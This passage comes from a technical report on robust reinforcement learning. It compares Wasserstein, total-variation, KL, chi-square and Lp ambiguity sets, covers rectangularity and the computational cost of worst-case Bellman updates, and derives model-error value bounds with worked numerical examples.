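A higher order concentrates caution near the edge. The three columns match at position 1 only because that position is a distance of 1 from the drop, and 1 to any power is 1. A move shorter than 1 counts for less as the order rises, so the effect of the order depends on the unit of distance.

The order also affects how much the adversary can lower the value with each kind of error. Suppose the walkway is replaced by a smooth ramp on which the value equals the position, and an action always lands at position 5. With an order-1 budget of 0.1, the adversary can shift every landing by 0.1 or send 2% of landings to position 0, and either change lowers the expected value to 4.9. An order-2 budget of 0.1 limits the mean squared shift to 0.1² = 0.01. The adversary can still shift every landing by 0.1, but it can send only 0.04%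 of landings to position 0, because the squared shift for each is 25, and this lowers the expected value by just 0.002. An order-2 set therefore suits a wrong mass or friction coefficient, which causes a small bias on every step, while an order-1 set leaves more room for rare jumps.

Abdullah and colleagues use the order-2 Wasserstein distance in their algorithm, as Zhu and colleagues explain, but they limit the average transport cost over the states and actions the policy visits. The adversary can then concentrate its changes on a few dangerous states and actions. This may be realistic if the simulator is inaccurate only for some states and actions, but the ambiguity set is no longer rectangular, so the robust Bellman equation doesn't apply.

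*Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues, 2026) and *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) take the p-th root of the transport cost. This report omits the root, so a radius of 0.1 at order 2 in those papers is a budget of 0.01 here. With a budget of ρ at order p, the expected value falls by at most ρ^(1/p) × L, because the average distance moved can't exceed the p-th root of the average of its p-th power.

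### Everything depends on the ground distance

The main objection to Wasserstein sets is that someone has to choose d, and a poor choice can protect the policy against the wrong errors. Even a change of units can cause this. Suppose the state of a Cart-Pole system includes the cart's position in metres and the pole's angle in radians, and d is the Euclidean distance. Tilting the pole by one degree then counts as the same distance as moving the cart 1.7 centimetres. If the designer records the angle in degrees instead, the physics is unchanged, but the same tilt counts as much as moving the cart a whole metre. This gives the adversary much less incentive to disturb the pole, so the resulting policy may be less robust to errors in the pole's angle.

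The usual reply is to rescale the coordinates. Nguyen and colleagues, who plan for a fleet of electric taxis under uncertain demand and travel times, weight each quantity by the inverse of its variance. They also add a term based on the map, so that a smooth change across neighbouring districts counts as smaller than a scattered one. Their system earned $1.22 million in a simulation based on New York taxi data, compared with $0.58 million to $0.70 million for the alternatives. But it also included an optimiser that kept every action feasible. The plain learning method in the comparison had neither this optimiser nor the Wasserstein set, so the comparison can't show whether the distance caused the gain.

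Queeney and colleagues make the transport cost independent of units by comparing each coordinate's change with the change the nominal model predicted. If a coordinate moves only 95% as far as predicted, its cost is (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025, whether distances are in metres or centimetres, and the total cost is the average over coordinates. This works well when the model has the wrong mass but badly for wind, because any movement in a coordinate that was predicted to stay still has infinite cost, so the adversary can't push a parked robot.

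A sensible distance is harder to define for images and symbols. A slight shake of a camera can change almost every pixel, while a distant pedestrian occupies only a few. Pixel distance is therefore large for a common disturbance and small for the sudden appearance of a pedestrian. Zhu and colleagues suggest measuring distance between learned features instead, but the result then depends on the quality of the features. For fault codes, there may be no sensible distance. A designer can then set the distance between any two different states to 1, but this reduces Wasserstein distance to total variation and removes its advantage.

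Critics also point to states that are close in space but have very different consequences. Sometimes the choice of distance is at fault. Two points on opposite sides of a thin wall may be 10 centimetres apart, so straight-line distance counts pushing a robot through the wall as a small change and lets the adversary do it easily. For navigation, Zhu and colleagues mention geodesic distance, which is the length of the shortest route the robot could take. For robot arms, they mention kinematic distance, which is based on how the arm moves.

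At the edge of the walkway, however, straight-line distance is right, because a small slip can move the walker between positions 0 and 1 even though their values are very different. If the designer used the difference in value as the distance instead, positions 1 and 10 would both be 10 units from the drop. Both landings would be worth 9.9 at a radius of 0.1, and the planner would again have no reason to avoid the edge. The ground distance should measure how easily an error can happen, because the value function already accounts for how much harm the error does.

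Limiting the Wasserstein distance doesn't guarantee that the worst-case model is physically possible. When Abdullah and colleagues used a neural network to represent the worst-case model for Cart-Pole, it produced transitions in which the pole's angle changed but its angular velocity did not. They therefore let the adversary change only a simulator's physical parameters. Every model in the set then obeys the simulator's equations, but the policy has no protection against errors that those parameters can't produce.

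Another reply is to learn the distance from data. Wu, Ning and Shi (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Control with End-to-End Statistically Guaranteed Metric Learning*, object that standard Wasserstein balls treat errors in all directions alike, even though errors in some directions matter much more for control. They study linear systems with additive disturbances and measure distance as the length of Λ(x − y), where Λ is a weight matrix. Their algorithm computes a robust controller, measures its cost from a range of starting states, adjusts Λ to reduce that cost, and repeats. In a numerical example and an inventory problem, the resulting controllers outperformed those from standard Wasserstein sets.

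Tuning a distance for performance may make the controller look better only because it has less protection. If every weight in Λ becomes ten times larger and the radius stays the same, the ball shrinks to a tenth of its width. Wu and colleagues therefore adjust the radius whenever Λ changes, and prove that the ball still contains the true distribution of disturbances with high probability. Their guarantee relies on recorded disturbances from the system itself. A designer who has only a simulator with the wrong friction has no such records, and must choose both the distance and the radius from knowledge of the machine.

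## The case for fitting the set to the expected error

On the walkway, total variation gave the right values when a fall could happen anywhere, and Wasserstein distance gave the better policy when the errors were small slips. This suggests a third view, that no distance is best in general. A good ambiguity set contains the errors that can occur and few others. If the set leaves out a real error, the policy may earn less than its robust value, and if it includes impossible errors, the policy gives up reward to guard against them. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) calls robust problems with different sets "fundamentally different" and warns that results for one set may not apply to another.

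### Sets that only reweight known outcomes

Two common alternatives come from statistics. For a nominal distribution μ and another distribution ν, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) and chi-square divergences are

KL(ν‖μ) = Σ ν(s) ln [ν(s)/μ(s)],

χ²(ν‖μ) = Σ [ν(s) − μ(s)]² / μ(s).

The ambiguity set contains every ν whose divergence from μ is at most ρ. The review *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024) calls KL the most common divergence of this kind in robust decision processes. Iyengar used it to represent statistical error, as did Nilim and El Ghaoui.

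Both formulas divide by the nominal probability. If μ gives a state zero probability and ν gives it a positive probability, the divergence is infinite, so no finite radius is large enough to admit ν. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* points out that KL and chi-square sets can therefore only reweight next states that are possible under the nominal model, while total-variation and Wasserstein balls can also include distributions that put probability on other states.

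Suppose a hospital robot carries a tray to a ward door. It can end up at the door, 10 centimetres short of it, or back in the store room 10 metres away. The nominal model gives these states probabilities of 0.9, 0 and 0.1. The table shows how far three possible errors lie from this model and whether each falls inside a set with the radius given at the top.

| True probabilities | TV, ρ = 0.1 | W₁, ρ = 0.1 m | KL, ρ = 0.05 | χ², ρ = 0.12 |
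|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns back twice as often (0.8, 0, 0.2) | 0.1, in | 1, out | 0.044, in | 0.111, in |
| Sometimes stops short (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.1, in | 0.01, in | infinite, out | infinite, out |
| Stops short whenever it doesn't turn back (0, 0.9, 0.1) | 0.9, out | 0.09, in | infinite, out | infinite, out |

KL and chi-square differ mainly in how they treat rare events. At the radii in the table, the probability of an event with a nominal probability of 0.001 can rise to 0.023 in the KL set, 0.012 in the chi-square set and 0.101 in the total-variation set. As the nominal probability falls towards zero, the KL and chi-square limits also fall to zero, while the total-variation limit stays close to 0.1.

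The adversary also reweights outcomes differently under KL and chi-square. Under KL, it multiplies each nominal probability by e^(−v/η) and rescales the results to sum to 1. A larger radius gives a smaller η, but every allowed state keeps some probability until the radius is large enough to put everything on the worst one. Under chi-square, the multiplier falls linearly as v rises until it reaches zero, so the best outcomes lose all their probability one at a time as the radius grows. Love and Bayraksan (2016), in *Phi-Divergence Constrained Ambiguous Stochastic Programs*, showed this on an electricity-planning problem with six scenarios, each observed once. At radii meant to give roughly 95% confidence, the chi-square adversary dropped three scenarios and gave the costliest one 64% of the probability, while the KL adversary dropped none and gave the costliest one 72%.

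Swapping the two arguments gives KL(μ‖ν), which some papers also call the KL divergence. A set defined by this divergence can add states but cannot drop any. When μ comes from observed frequencies, the set contains the distributions that make the observed data likely enough (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024, *Distributionally Robust Optimization*). Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem used it for robust decision processes. At a radius of 0.05, it allows an unobserved state a probability of up to 4.9%. A state with that probability would be missing from 60 samples about 5% of the time, so with 60 samples the limit is close to the smallest probability the data can rule out. With very little data, the limit is high. When Love and Bayraksan left the costliest scenario unobserved, with only five observations of the others, the adversary gave it 63% of the probability.

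### When to keep the support

Keeping the support is right when the zeros in the nominal model come from knowledge of the system. A shop with five units on the shelf and no delivery due cannot have six tomorrow. If customers' habits change, the probabilities of tomorrow's possible stock levels will change, but the list of possible levels won't. A KL or chi-square set fits this kind of error well.

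A total-variation set can also stay within such limits if the designer excludes new states. Kuhn and colleagues note that most work on total-variation sets in distributionally robust optimisation uses this restricted version. For the delivery robot described earlier, excluding the breakdown raises the worst case from 5.2 to 6.2, because the adversary must then move the same probability to "late".

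Zeros estimated from counts are less reliable. An event that happens once in 1,000 steps is missing from 1,000 samples 37% of the time. Its estimated probability is then zero, so no KL or chi-square ball of any radius around the estimate contains the true model. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) makes this objection and recommends Wasserstein sets for rare discrete events. These sets help only if the ground distance places the rare event close enough to the observed outcomes. The problem is worse with continuous states, as *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) explains. A finite sample puts all its probability on a finite number of points, and a continuous distribution gives those points probability zero, so a KL ball around the sample never contains the true distribution.

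Love and Bayraksan instead suggest a divergence that cannot add outcomes when the scenarios come strictly from observation and the designer has little theory about the problem. They would allow additions when experts can name unobserved scenarios of interest. Their advice is reasonable for frequent outcomes but risky for rare failures, which are often the reason for planning robustly. A compromise is to list every physically possible next state and give the unobserved ones a small nominal probability. If that probability is 0.1% for each state, the KL set in the table would allow it to rise to as much as 2.3%.

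### Norms, weights and physical parameters

Clavier, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Lp Norms*, study a broad family of sets that limit the size of the change x = ν − μ by

(Σ wₛ |x(s)|ᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ ρ,

where the weights wₛ are positive. (Here p is the order of the norm, unrelated to the order of a Wasserstein distance.) With equal weights of 1, the L1 norm is twice the total variation, and L∞, the limit for large p, is the largest change in any single probability. The family doesn't include KL or chi-square sets.

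The order of the norm determines how the set treats concentrated errors. Suppose there are 100 possible next states. The first error changes every probability by 0.001, half of them up and half down. The second moves 0.05 of probability from one state to another. Both have a total variation of 0.05, but their L2 sizes are 0.01 and 0.071. An L2 ball of radius 0.01 contains the first error and excludes the second, which suits a designer who expects many small estimation errors and no large one.

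The penalty also depends on a different measure of spread in the value function v for each norm, and *Towards Minimax Optimality of Model-based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this relationship for computation. As long as no probability reaches zero, the penalty is proportional to the span of v under L1, to the square root of the summed squared differences from the mean under L2, and to the summed absolute differences from the median under L∞.

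Weights let the designer trust some probabilities more than others. If records show precisely how often a robot reaches its charging dock, a large weight on the dock keeps that probability almost fixed. Clavier and colleagues cite Russel and colleagues (2019) on optimising such weights. But weights cannot represent which states are easily confused with each other. A weighted L1 norm equals an order-1 Wasserstein distance in which any two different states x and y are wₓ + w_y apart. Because this distance depends only on the weights, two neighbouring positions can be as far apart as two distant ones.

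When the designer knows which physical quantity is uncertain, the set can consist of the models that a simulator produces as that quantity varies, such as a cart's mass between 0.9 and 1.1 kilograms. Abdullah and colleagues used a set of this kind to avoid impossible transitions. It can include a heavier cart whose next states never overlap with those of the nominal cart, without including every other model at total variation 1 from the nominal model. The drawback is that the set isn't rectangular, because the same mass applies to every state and action.

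### Caution that comes from rectangularity

Making such a set rectangular can add caution under any distance, because the adversary can then use a different mass in every state. In Grand-Clément's example, the added caution is easy to compute. An unknown probability p, from 0 to 1, governs two states, the process is equally likely to start in either, and only the first reward counts.

- In the first state, the best action earns 1 − p on average.
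- In the second state, a safe action earns 0 and a gamble earns 2p − 1 on average.

If p is the same in both states, a high p hurts in the first state and helps the gamble in the second. Taking the gamble half the time earns

½(1 − p) + ½ × ½(2p − 1) = ¼,

whatever p is. A rectangular set lets the adversary choose p = 1 in the first state and p = 0 in the second. The gamble then looks terrible, so the robust policy always plays safe. Its robust value is 0, and if p really is the same in both states and equal to 1, it earns only 0. The designer has lost a guaranteed ¼ by ignoring the link between the two states.

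Errors can also be linked within a state, as when a wet patch of floor affects every move a robot makes from it. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that an s-rectangular set can represent such links. This can make a policy less cautious, as in the coin-toss example, but the effect depends on the radius. Clavier and colleagues give an s-rectangular L1 set one budget for all A actions, equal to A times the budget for a single action. This set contains the corresponding (s,a)-rectangular set and also lets the adversary use the whole budget on one action. Every policy's worst-case value is therefore at least as low under the s-rectangular set.

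Ramani (2023) shows more generally, in *Robust Markov decision processes with data-driven, distance-based ambiguity sets*, that for each set in a family of s-rectangular sets, some (s,a)-rectangular set gives the same optimal robust value, provided the distance is convex and lower semicontinuous. Ramani therefore doubts the common belief that (s,a)-rectangular sets are more conservative than s-rectangular ones. That belief is reliable only when the two sets being compared allow the same distributions for each action taken separately.

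Factor sets also link errors across states, because each next-state distribution is a known mixture of the same few uncertain distributions, such as the possible courses of a disease. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) found that a factor set gave a less pessimistic estimate for the nominal policy than an s-rectangular set with the same budget. But Grand-Clément proves that, if rewards don't depend on the next state, every stationary policy has the same worst case under a compact factor set as under that set's (s,a)-rectangular extension. In such problems, any gain comes from admitting fewer distributions for each state-action pair, which a rectangular set could also do. If rewards do depend on the next state, even evaluating a policy can be NP-hard with a single factor. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) likewise concludes that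 non-rectangular sets compatible with dynamic programming give no "genuinely distinct assessment" of a policy.

One way around this is to add information to the state, such as the number of failures so far when the designer expects at most two in a run. Grand-Clément shows that this restores a Bellman equation for the sets that limit how often the adversary may intervene. However, the policy must be able to detect when a failure has happened, and a single unlucky transition may not reveal it.

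### The risk of tailoring

The main objection to a tailored set is that the designer may not know enough to build one. If the designer is wrong about which quantity varies, the guarantee is precise but covers different errors from the ones that occur. Using a plain total-variation ball requires less knowledge of the expected errors.

Tailoring the set can also make a policy look better than it is. Removing a model from the set never lowers a policy's robust value and may raise it. Excluding the breakdown raised the delivery robot's worst-case value, although nothing about the robot had changed. A high robust value on an adjusted set is therefore weak evidence that the policy is good, and robust values from two different sets don't show which policy is better.

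One solution is to test the policies on environments that were not used to build the set. A company with ten robot arms could use records from eight to choose the set, then run the resulting policies on the other two. Every policy then gets the same test, regardless of which distance defined its set. Ramani's experiments use a similar check with a known true model, measuring how often a policy's true value is at least its robust value.

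Held-out tests stop working if the designer keeps adjusting the set until the policy passes, because the test environments become part of the tuning. They can also miss rare failures. If each step has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failure, it takes about 3,000 test steps to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

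## How hard the worst case is to compute

Testing several ambiguity sets on held-out environments means solving a robust problem for each one, often at several radii, so computing time limits what a designer can try. Nearly all of that time goes into the inner problem, the small optimisation a robust planner solves to value one action in one state. A standard planner with a known model instead averages over S next states, which takes about S steps. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, one sweep of robust value iteration contains 10,000 inner problems, and at γ = 0.99 it takes about 460 sweeps to cut the starting error to a hundredth of its size.

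An ordinary decision process can be solved without sweeps, using a single linear program with one variable per state. Grand-Clément derives a linear program for (s,a)-rectangular sets with flat faces, which include total-variation and Wasserstein balls on a finite state space. Robust planners still use sweeps because this program has a separate block of variables for every deterministic policy, and 10 actions in each of 100 states give 10¹⁰⁰ policies.

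### Total variation: one sort

Under total variation, ranking the next states and moving ρ of probability from the top to the bottom is already an exact algorithm. The ranking is the slowest part, at around S log S steps for each state-action pair. There is also a dual formula with a single unknown η, which acts as a cap on the values:

worst-case average = max over η of Σ μ(s) min{v(s), η} − ρ (η − min v),

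with η between the lowest and highest values of v. Lowering some values to the cap can't raise an average, and the capped function has a span of η − min v, so no model in the ball can bring its average down by more than ρ times that. Every η therefore gives a lower limit on the worst case. Raising the cap slightly changes the result at a rate equal to the nominal probability above the cap, minus ρ. The best cap is therefore the lowest value with no more than ρ of probability above it.

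Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2018), in *Fast Bellman Updates for Robust MDPs*, use an example with four next states worth 4, 3, 2 and 1, whose nominal probabilities are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1. The nominal average is 2.6. With ρ = 0.3, the four possible caps give:

| Cap η | Average of capped values | Charge 0.3 × (η − 1) | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
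| 4 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

The worst case is 1.8. Sorting the states by value gives the same answer in two steps. The adversary moves probability to the state worth 1, taking first 0.2 from the state worth 4 and then 0.1 from the state worth 3.

Ho and colleagues follow the worst case as the radius grows from zero. In the example, the average falls at a rate of 3 per unit of radius until ρ = 0.2, then at 2 until ρ = 0.5, then at 1 until ρ = 0.9, where all the probability is on the worst state. One run therefore gives the worst case for every radius, but only for the current v, which changes from sweep to sweep in a way that depends on the radius. On problems with 50 to 400 states, their method was about 1,000 times faster than Gurobi, a commercial optimisation package that solved the same inner problem as a general linear program.

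If rewards depend only on the current state and action, every state-action pair uses the same v, so the states need to be ranked only once per sweep. Each pair then needs at most about S further steps, which makes a sweep under total variation only slightly slower than an ordinary one.

### Wasserstein: a search from every next state

For a Wasserstein ball, the adversary chooses a transport plan ω, so the inner problem is the linear program

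minimise Σ ω(x,y) v(y), subject to Σ ω(x,y) d(x,y)ᵖ ≤ ρ,

where the amounts leaving each x must add up to μ(x) and no amount can be negative. It has S² unknowns, a million for each state-action pair when there are 1,000 states.

The dual has one unknown, a price λ on the transport budget. Hafsi and colleagues build their method on this form, which in the present notation is

worst-case average = max over λ ≥ 0 of Σ μ(x) min over y of [v(y) + λ d(x,y)ᵖ] − λρ.

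Once λ is fixed, the nominal next states no longer compete for the budget. Each x looks for its own best destination y, weighing a low value against the price of the trip. This suggests a simple algorithm:

1. Pick a trial price λ.
2. For every nominal next state, compare all S destinations, including staying put.
3. Add up the transport cost of the chosen moves. If it exceeds ρ, raise λ; if it falls short, lower λ.
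4. Repeat, halving the range of possible prices each time.

The best price is never above (nominal average − min v)/ρ, so the search has a finite range to start from.

The four states now lie on a line at 0, 1, 3 and 4 metres, in order of falling value, and the order-1 radius is 0.9 metres. At λ = 0.5, all the probability moves to the state worth 1. The average transport distance is then 2.1 metres, which exceeds the radius, so λ is too low. At λ = 0.8, probability moves from the state worth 4 to the state worth 3 and from the state worth 2 to the state worth 1, which uses 0.6 metres. At λ = 2/3, leaving probability at the state worth 3 and moving it to the state worth 1 give the same objective value. Moving 0.1 of probability between these two states uses the remaining 0.3 metres. The worst case is again 1.8, because the two radii were chosen to give the same result.

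With four states, the Wasserstein worst case takes 4 × 4 = 16 comparisons for each trial value of the Lagrange multiplier, so halving the search interval 20 times takes 320. For total variation, sorting the four states takes fewer than ten comparisons. With 1,000 states, a single state-action pair takes about 20 million comparisons for Wasserstein and about 10,000 for total variation.

Much of this gap comes from repeated work. The best destination from x at a given λ depends on v and not on the current state or action. Once per sweep, a planner can therefore list the values of λ at which each x changes its destination, which takes about S² log S steps. The planner then looks up the destinations for each state-action pair, so trying one value of λ takes around S log S steps instead of S². If the nominal model allows only a few next states, the planner needs to look up only those. On a line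 with an order-1 distance, two passes along the states find all S minima, because the distance between two states is the sum of the distances between neighbouring states along the way. On a finite problem, then, Wasserstein distance is slower but seldom impractical.

Ho and colleagues also solve the weighted L1 case, a special case of Wasserstein, without these lists. Several states can then receive probability, and the computation can grow as S² in bad cases, but their method still ran about 100 times faster than Gurobi.

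### One budget for all the actions in a state

When each state has a single budget, the adversary divides it among the actions, so the planner can no longer solve the inner problem for each action separately.

Ho and colleagues compute the worst case by searching for a single number, the state's value u. They guess u and compute, for each action, the smallest budget needed to bring its value down to u. If these budgets add up to no more than the total budget, the adversary can achieve u, and the next guess is lower.

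Suppose the example state has a second action with the same immediate reward, nominal probabilities of 0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and an average next value of 2.2. If each action has its own total-variation budget of 0.3, the worst-case averages are 1.8 for the first action and 1.6 for the second, so the first is best. If the actions share a budget of 0.3, lowering both averages to 2.0 uses 0.2 on the first action and 0.1 on the second. The guaranteed next value is therefore 2.0, which the decision maker achieves by choosing each action with probability 1/2.

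For total variation, updating one state in this way takes about SA log(SA) steps, compared with SA log S for separate budgets. In tests with up to 200 states and as many actions, the method was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than Gurobi in most cases, and about 10 times slower than a non-robust update. Ho and colleagues left Wasserstein balls to future work. The same search over u applies to them, but each value of u tried requires a search over the Lagrange multiplier for each action, which takes about S²A log²(1/ε) steps in total without shared lists.

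### Two models called "Wasserstein"

The fastest published algorithms for "Wasserstein distributionally robust MDPs" solve a problem that Insoon Yang introduced in 2017, which differs from the one discussed so far. Its ball contains distributions over whole transition models, as in Derman and Mannor's regularisation result, instead of distributions over next states, and it needs no distance between states. The N models at the centre of the ball might be, for instance, a forest manager's yearly estimates of the chances of growth and wildfire.

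A decision problem with an uncertain distribution over transition models reduces to an ordinary robust one if nature draws a new model at every step, independently across states, and the decision maker never sees it. Only the average model matters in that case. For example, a wildfire risk that is 0 or 0.2 with equal chance, redrawn every year, gives every sequence of events the same probability as a constant risk of 0.1. Grand-Clément proves that if the possible average models form a compact convex set, the problem is equivalent to an s-rectangular robust decision process over that set. If nature draws the model once and keeps it, the reduction fails and planning is intractable in general, even with a known distribution over just two models.

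*First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Kroer, 2020) presents the second kind of model as a remedy for the conservatism of robust planning. Under the reduction, the adversary still picks the worst average model, so any gain in reward has to come from a smaller set of average models.

Their algorithm avoids solving each Bellman update exactly. The policy and the adversary take turns making small improvements against each other, and the values are refreshed after each batch of steps. The final policy is a weighted average of all those along the way. For a complete solution, the number of operations grows as

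N A^2.5 S^3.5 log S log(1/ε) / ε^1.5,

compared with N^3.5 A^3.5 S^4.5 log²(1/ε) for value iteration with a standard interior-point solver. The method scales much better with the number of models but worse with accuracy: a tenfold smaller ε multiplies the main term by about 32. With 30 states and 30 actions, the running time rose from 1.6 seconds for 5 models to 120 seconds for 70. Those tests used γ = 0.8, an effective horizon of only five steps.

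Yu, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Bellman Updates for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust MDPs*, point out that the first-order method performs poorly when γ is close to 1 or the solution has to be accurate. Their method splits the update twice. An outer search over the state's value, as in Ho and colleagues, separates the actions. An inner search over a Lagrange multiplier on the expected value separates the N estimated models. This leaves a problem with S unknowns for each action and model, and its form depends on the norm. At order 1, it has a sorted, piecewise-linear solution. At order 2, it means finding the nearest probability distribution to a given point. At order ∞, each probability has its own upper and lower limit, so no outer search is needed.

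| Method | Operations to update one state |
|---|---|
| Interior-point solver | N^3.5 A^3.5 S^3.5 log(1/ε) |
| Grand-Clément and Kroer | N A^2.5 S^2.5 log S / ε^1.5 |
| Yu and colleagues, order 1 | SA log S + NSA log²(1/ε) |
| Yu and colleagues, order 2 | NSA log S log²(1/ε) |
| Yu and colleagues, order ∞ | SA (log S + N) |

On random problems with 50 to 110 states, Yu and colleagues found that their updates were several orders of magnitude faster than both Gurobi and the first-order method.

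None of this speeds up the worst-case computation for a ball around a next-state distribution. The running time grows nearly linearly in S because the norm treats all states as equally far apart, so there is no search over destinations. At order 1, the set is a total-variation set. Moving the N models by an average L1 distance of ρ can't move their mean by more than ρ. Conversely, any shift in the mean can be divided among the models so that their average L1 movement equals the shift. This works if probability is taken from a state only in models that assign it some. The possible average models are therefore all those within a summed L1 distance of ρ from the mean estimate, which is a total-variation budget of ρ/2 shared by the actions. A planner can average the N estimates once and then use Ho and colleagues' algorithm, whose running time doesn't depend on N.

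### When the exact inner problem is out of reach

When states are continuous, as with a robot arm's joint angles, the possible next states can't be listed, and a neural network usually replaces the table of values. Finding the worst case then requires searching a continuous space under either distance. Total variation needs one global search for the lowest value, while Wasserstein distance needs a search around every sampled next state x. At order 1, that search can be limited to states within (v(x) − min v)/λ of x, where λ is the penalty per unit of distance, because the penalty for moving farther exceeds any possible reduction in value. A small ambiguity set radius usually means a large λ, so these searches stay fairly local.

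The most direct substitute is a sampled dual. The planner draws next states x from the nominal model, minimises v(y) + λd(x,y)ᵖ numerically over y for each one, averages the results and adjusts λ. A poor choice of λ makes the estimate too low, which is safe, but a search that misses a bad destination makes it too high. In the four-state example, leaving the state worth 1 out of the search gives 2.05 instead of 1.8. Sampling also pushes the estimate up on average, because the planner picks the λ that gives the highest estimate on its sample. Errors accumulate over time, so an error of at most δ in every inner problem can shift the final values by up to γδ/(1−γ), which is 0.99 when δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. With a neural network, δ is usually unknown, so this bound can't be calculated.

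Zhu and colleagues list choices that can make transport methods fail, including an unstable dual critic, the network that learns the test function. Hafsi and colleagues mention training a network in advance to do the destination search, but the approximation theorem they cite covers only a compact class of value functions, and their own results don't rely on it.

A penalty method fixes λ and drops the radius. The adversary can then move any amount of probability, with a penalty of λ per unit of transport cost. This removes the search over λ and is especially convenient for linear systems with quadratic costs, where the Riccati equation, a matrix recursion, gives the solution. In the four-state example, λ = 2/3 gives a penalised average of 2.4, so the worst case for any radius ρ is at least 2.4 − 2ρ/3. This bound is exact at ρ = 0.9, but at ρ = 0.3 it gives 2.2 when the worst case is 2.3.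 Over a whole run, the robust value can lie below the penalised value by up to γλρ/(1−γ). The designer also loses control of the radius, since the adversary uses more transport in some states than in others.

Queeney and colleagues' perturbation method simplifies the transport plan by giving each recorded next state a single worse replacement. The linear program has an optimal plan with at most one more move than there are nominal next states, so that plan splits the probability of at most one of them. With n equally weighted samples for a state-action pair, forbidding that split changes the worst case by at most 1/n of the span of v. The loss is therefore at most 1% of the span with 100 samples, but when there is only one possible nominal next state, as on the walkway, it can be the whole effect of the ambiguity set. This assumes that the search finds the best replacements, but a gradient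 search may stop at a mildly bad state and never reach the cliff behind it.

Policy-gradient methods improve a policy's parameters directly, without solving for the best action in every state. They run into difficulty because the worst-case model changes with the policy and can change abruptly. In the three-state example with a shared p between 0.4 and 0.8, let q be the probability of playing action 1. Below q = 0.5, the worst p is 0.8, and the worst-case chance of reaching the good state rises by 0.6 per unit of q. Above q = 0.5, the worst p is 0.4, and the chance falls by 0.2 per unit. The best policy is the coin toss, q = 0.5, where the slope jumps from 0.6 to -0.2 and there is no ordinary gradient.

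Hafsi and colleagues calculate how the robust value changes with the policy for Wasserstein balls in problems with a fixed number of steps. If the worst-case model is unique, they hold it fixed and differentiate the policy's value under it. If several models tie, they compute a separate slope for each direction of policy change, using the tied model that gives the smallest improvement. For finite problems, they turn this into a method that never lowers the robust value from one iteration to the next. Its limit points are policies that no small change improves to first order, though they may still be far from optimal. The double-loop method in *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* reaches the global optimum in tabular problems by approximately recomputing the worst-case model before each policy update.

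For larger problems, Hafsi and colleagues train one network to estimate the robust values through the dual and another to represent the policy. The policy-update formula assumes that the optimal dual multiplier and the worst-case next states are unique, but training a network doesn't guarantee this. In their tests on finite problems, the learned policies came close to the exact solution from robust dynamic programming, provided the update also passed derivatives from later steps back through the worst-case next states. Their continuous-control example has no exact solution to compare with.

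## How much value is lost when the model is wrong

A planner that solves every inner problem exactly still uses a nominal model that is partly wrong, and the error can affect every step. Total variation and Wasserstein distance each give an upper bound on the value lost over a whole run, and both bounds follow from the same short derivation.

### From one step to a whole run

Let P be the true model and P̂ the nominal one, with the same rewards r(s,a) between 0 and 1. Let v and v̂ be their optimal values, and let E be the largest gap between v(s) and v̂(s) in any state. The two Bellman equations differ only in the expected next value. Both take a maximum over actions, and two maxima can't differ by more than the largest difference for a single action, so

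|v(s) − v̂(s)| ≤ γ maxₐ |Σ P(s′) v(s′) − Σ P̂(s′) v̂(s′)|.

Adding and subtracting Σ P(s′) v̂(s′) splits the difference into two parts:

- Σ P(s′) [v(s′) − v̂(s′)], which is at most E in size because it is an average of gaps no larger than E.
- Σ [P(s′) − P̂(s′)] v̂(s′), the one-step error in the expected value. Let B be its largest size over all states and actions.

Therefore E ≤ γE + γB, which gives E ≤ γB/(1−γ).

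The dual forms of the two distances then limit B. Suppose P̂ is wrong by at most δ in total variation, and by at most w in order-1 Wasserstein distance, for every state and action. Then

E ≤ γ/(1−γ) × (span of v̂) × δ,

E ≤ γ/(1−γ) × (Lipschitz constant of v̂) × w.

The argument works equally well with v in place of v̂. *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning from Data, and Sample Complexity* (Zhou, Song and Yüksel, 2024) proves the Wasserstein version this way and credits the result to *Model approximation in MDPs with unbounded per-step cost* (Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024), which gives the bounds for both distances.

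A designer usually cares less about the predicted value than about the reward lost by running the nominal model's optimal policy in the real environment. Two errors can add up here. The nominal model may undervalue the policy that is really best, and it may overvalue the policy that looks best. Each error is at most γB/(1−γ), so the loss is at most

2γB/(1−γ).

Zhou and colleagues also prove a version that uses only the true value function v. If B′ is the largest one-step error in the average of v, the loss is at most 2γB′/(1−γ)². The multiplier on the error is 180 at γ = 0.9 and 19,800 at γ = 0.99, compared with 18 and 198 in the first version. The first version is more practical for most planners because they have already computed v̂. The second helps when v̂ has jumps that v lacks. For example, a nominal model that groups positions into cells gives every position in a cell the same value,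 so v̂ jumps at the cell boundaries and has no finite Lipschitz constant.

### Where a Lipschitz value function comes from

The total-variation bound needs no further assumption, since rewards between 0 and 1 keep the span below 1/(1−γ). The Wasserstein bound needs a limit on how steep the value function is, and that depends on the environment. Two conditions are enough:

- The reward for each action changes by at most C per unit of distance between states.
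- For each action, two states a distance x apart have next-state distributions at most Lx apart in order-1 Wasserstein distance.

With L below 1, the dynamics pull neighbouring states together. With L above 1, they can push them apart.

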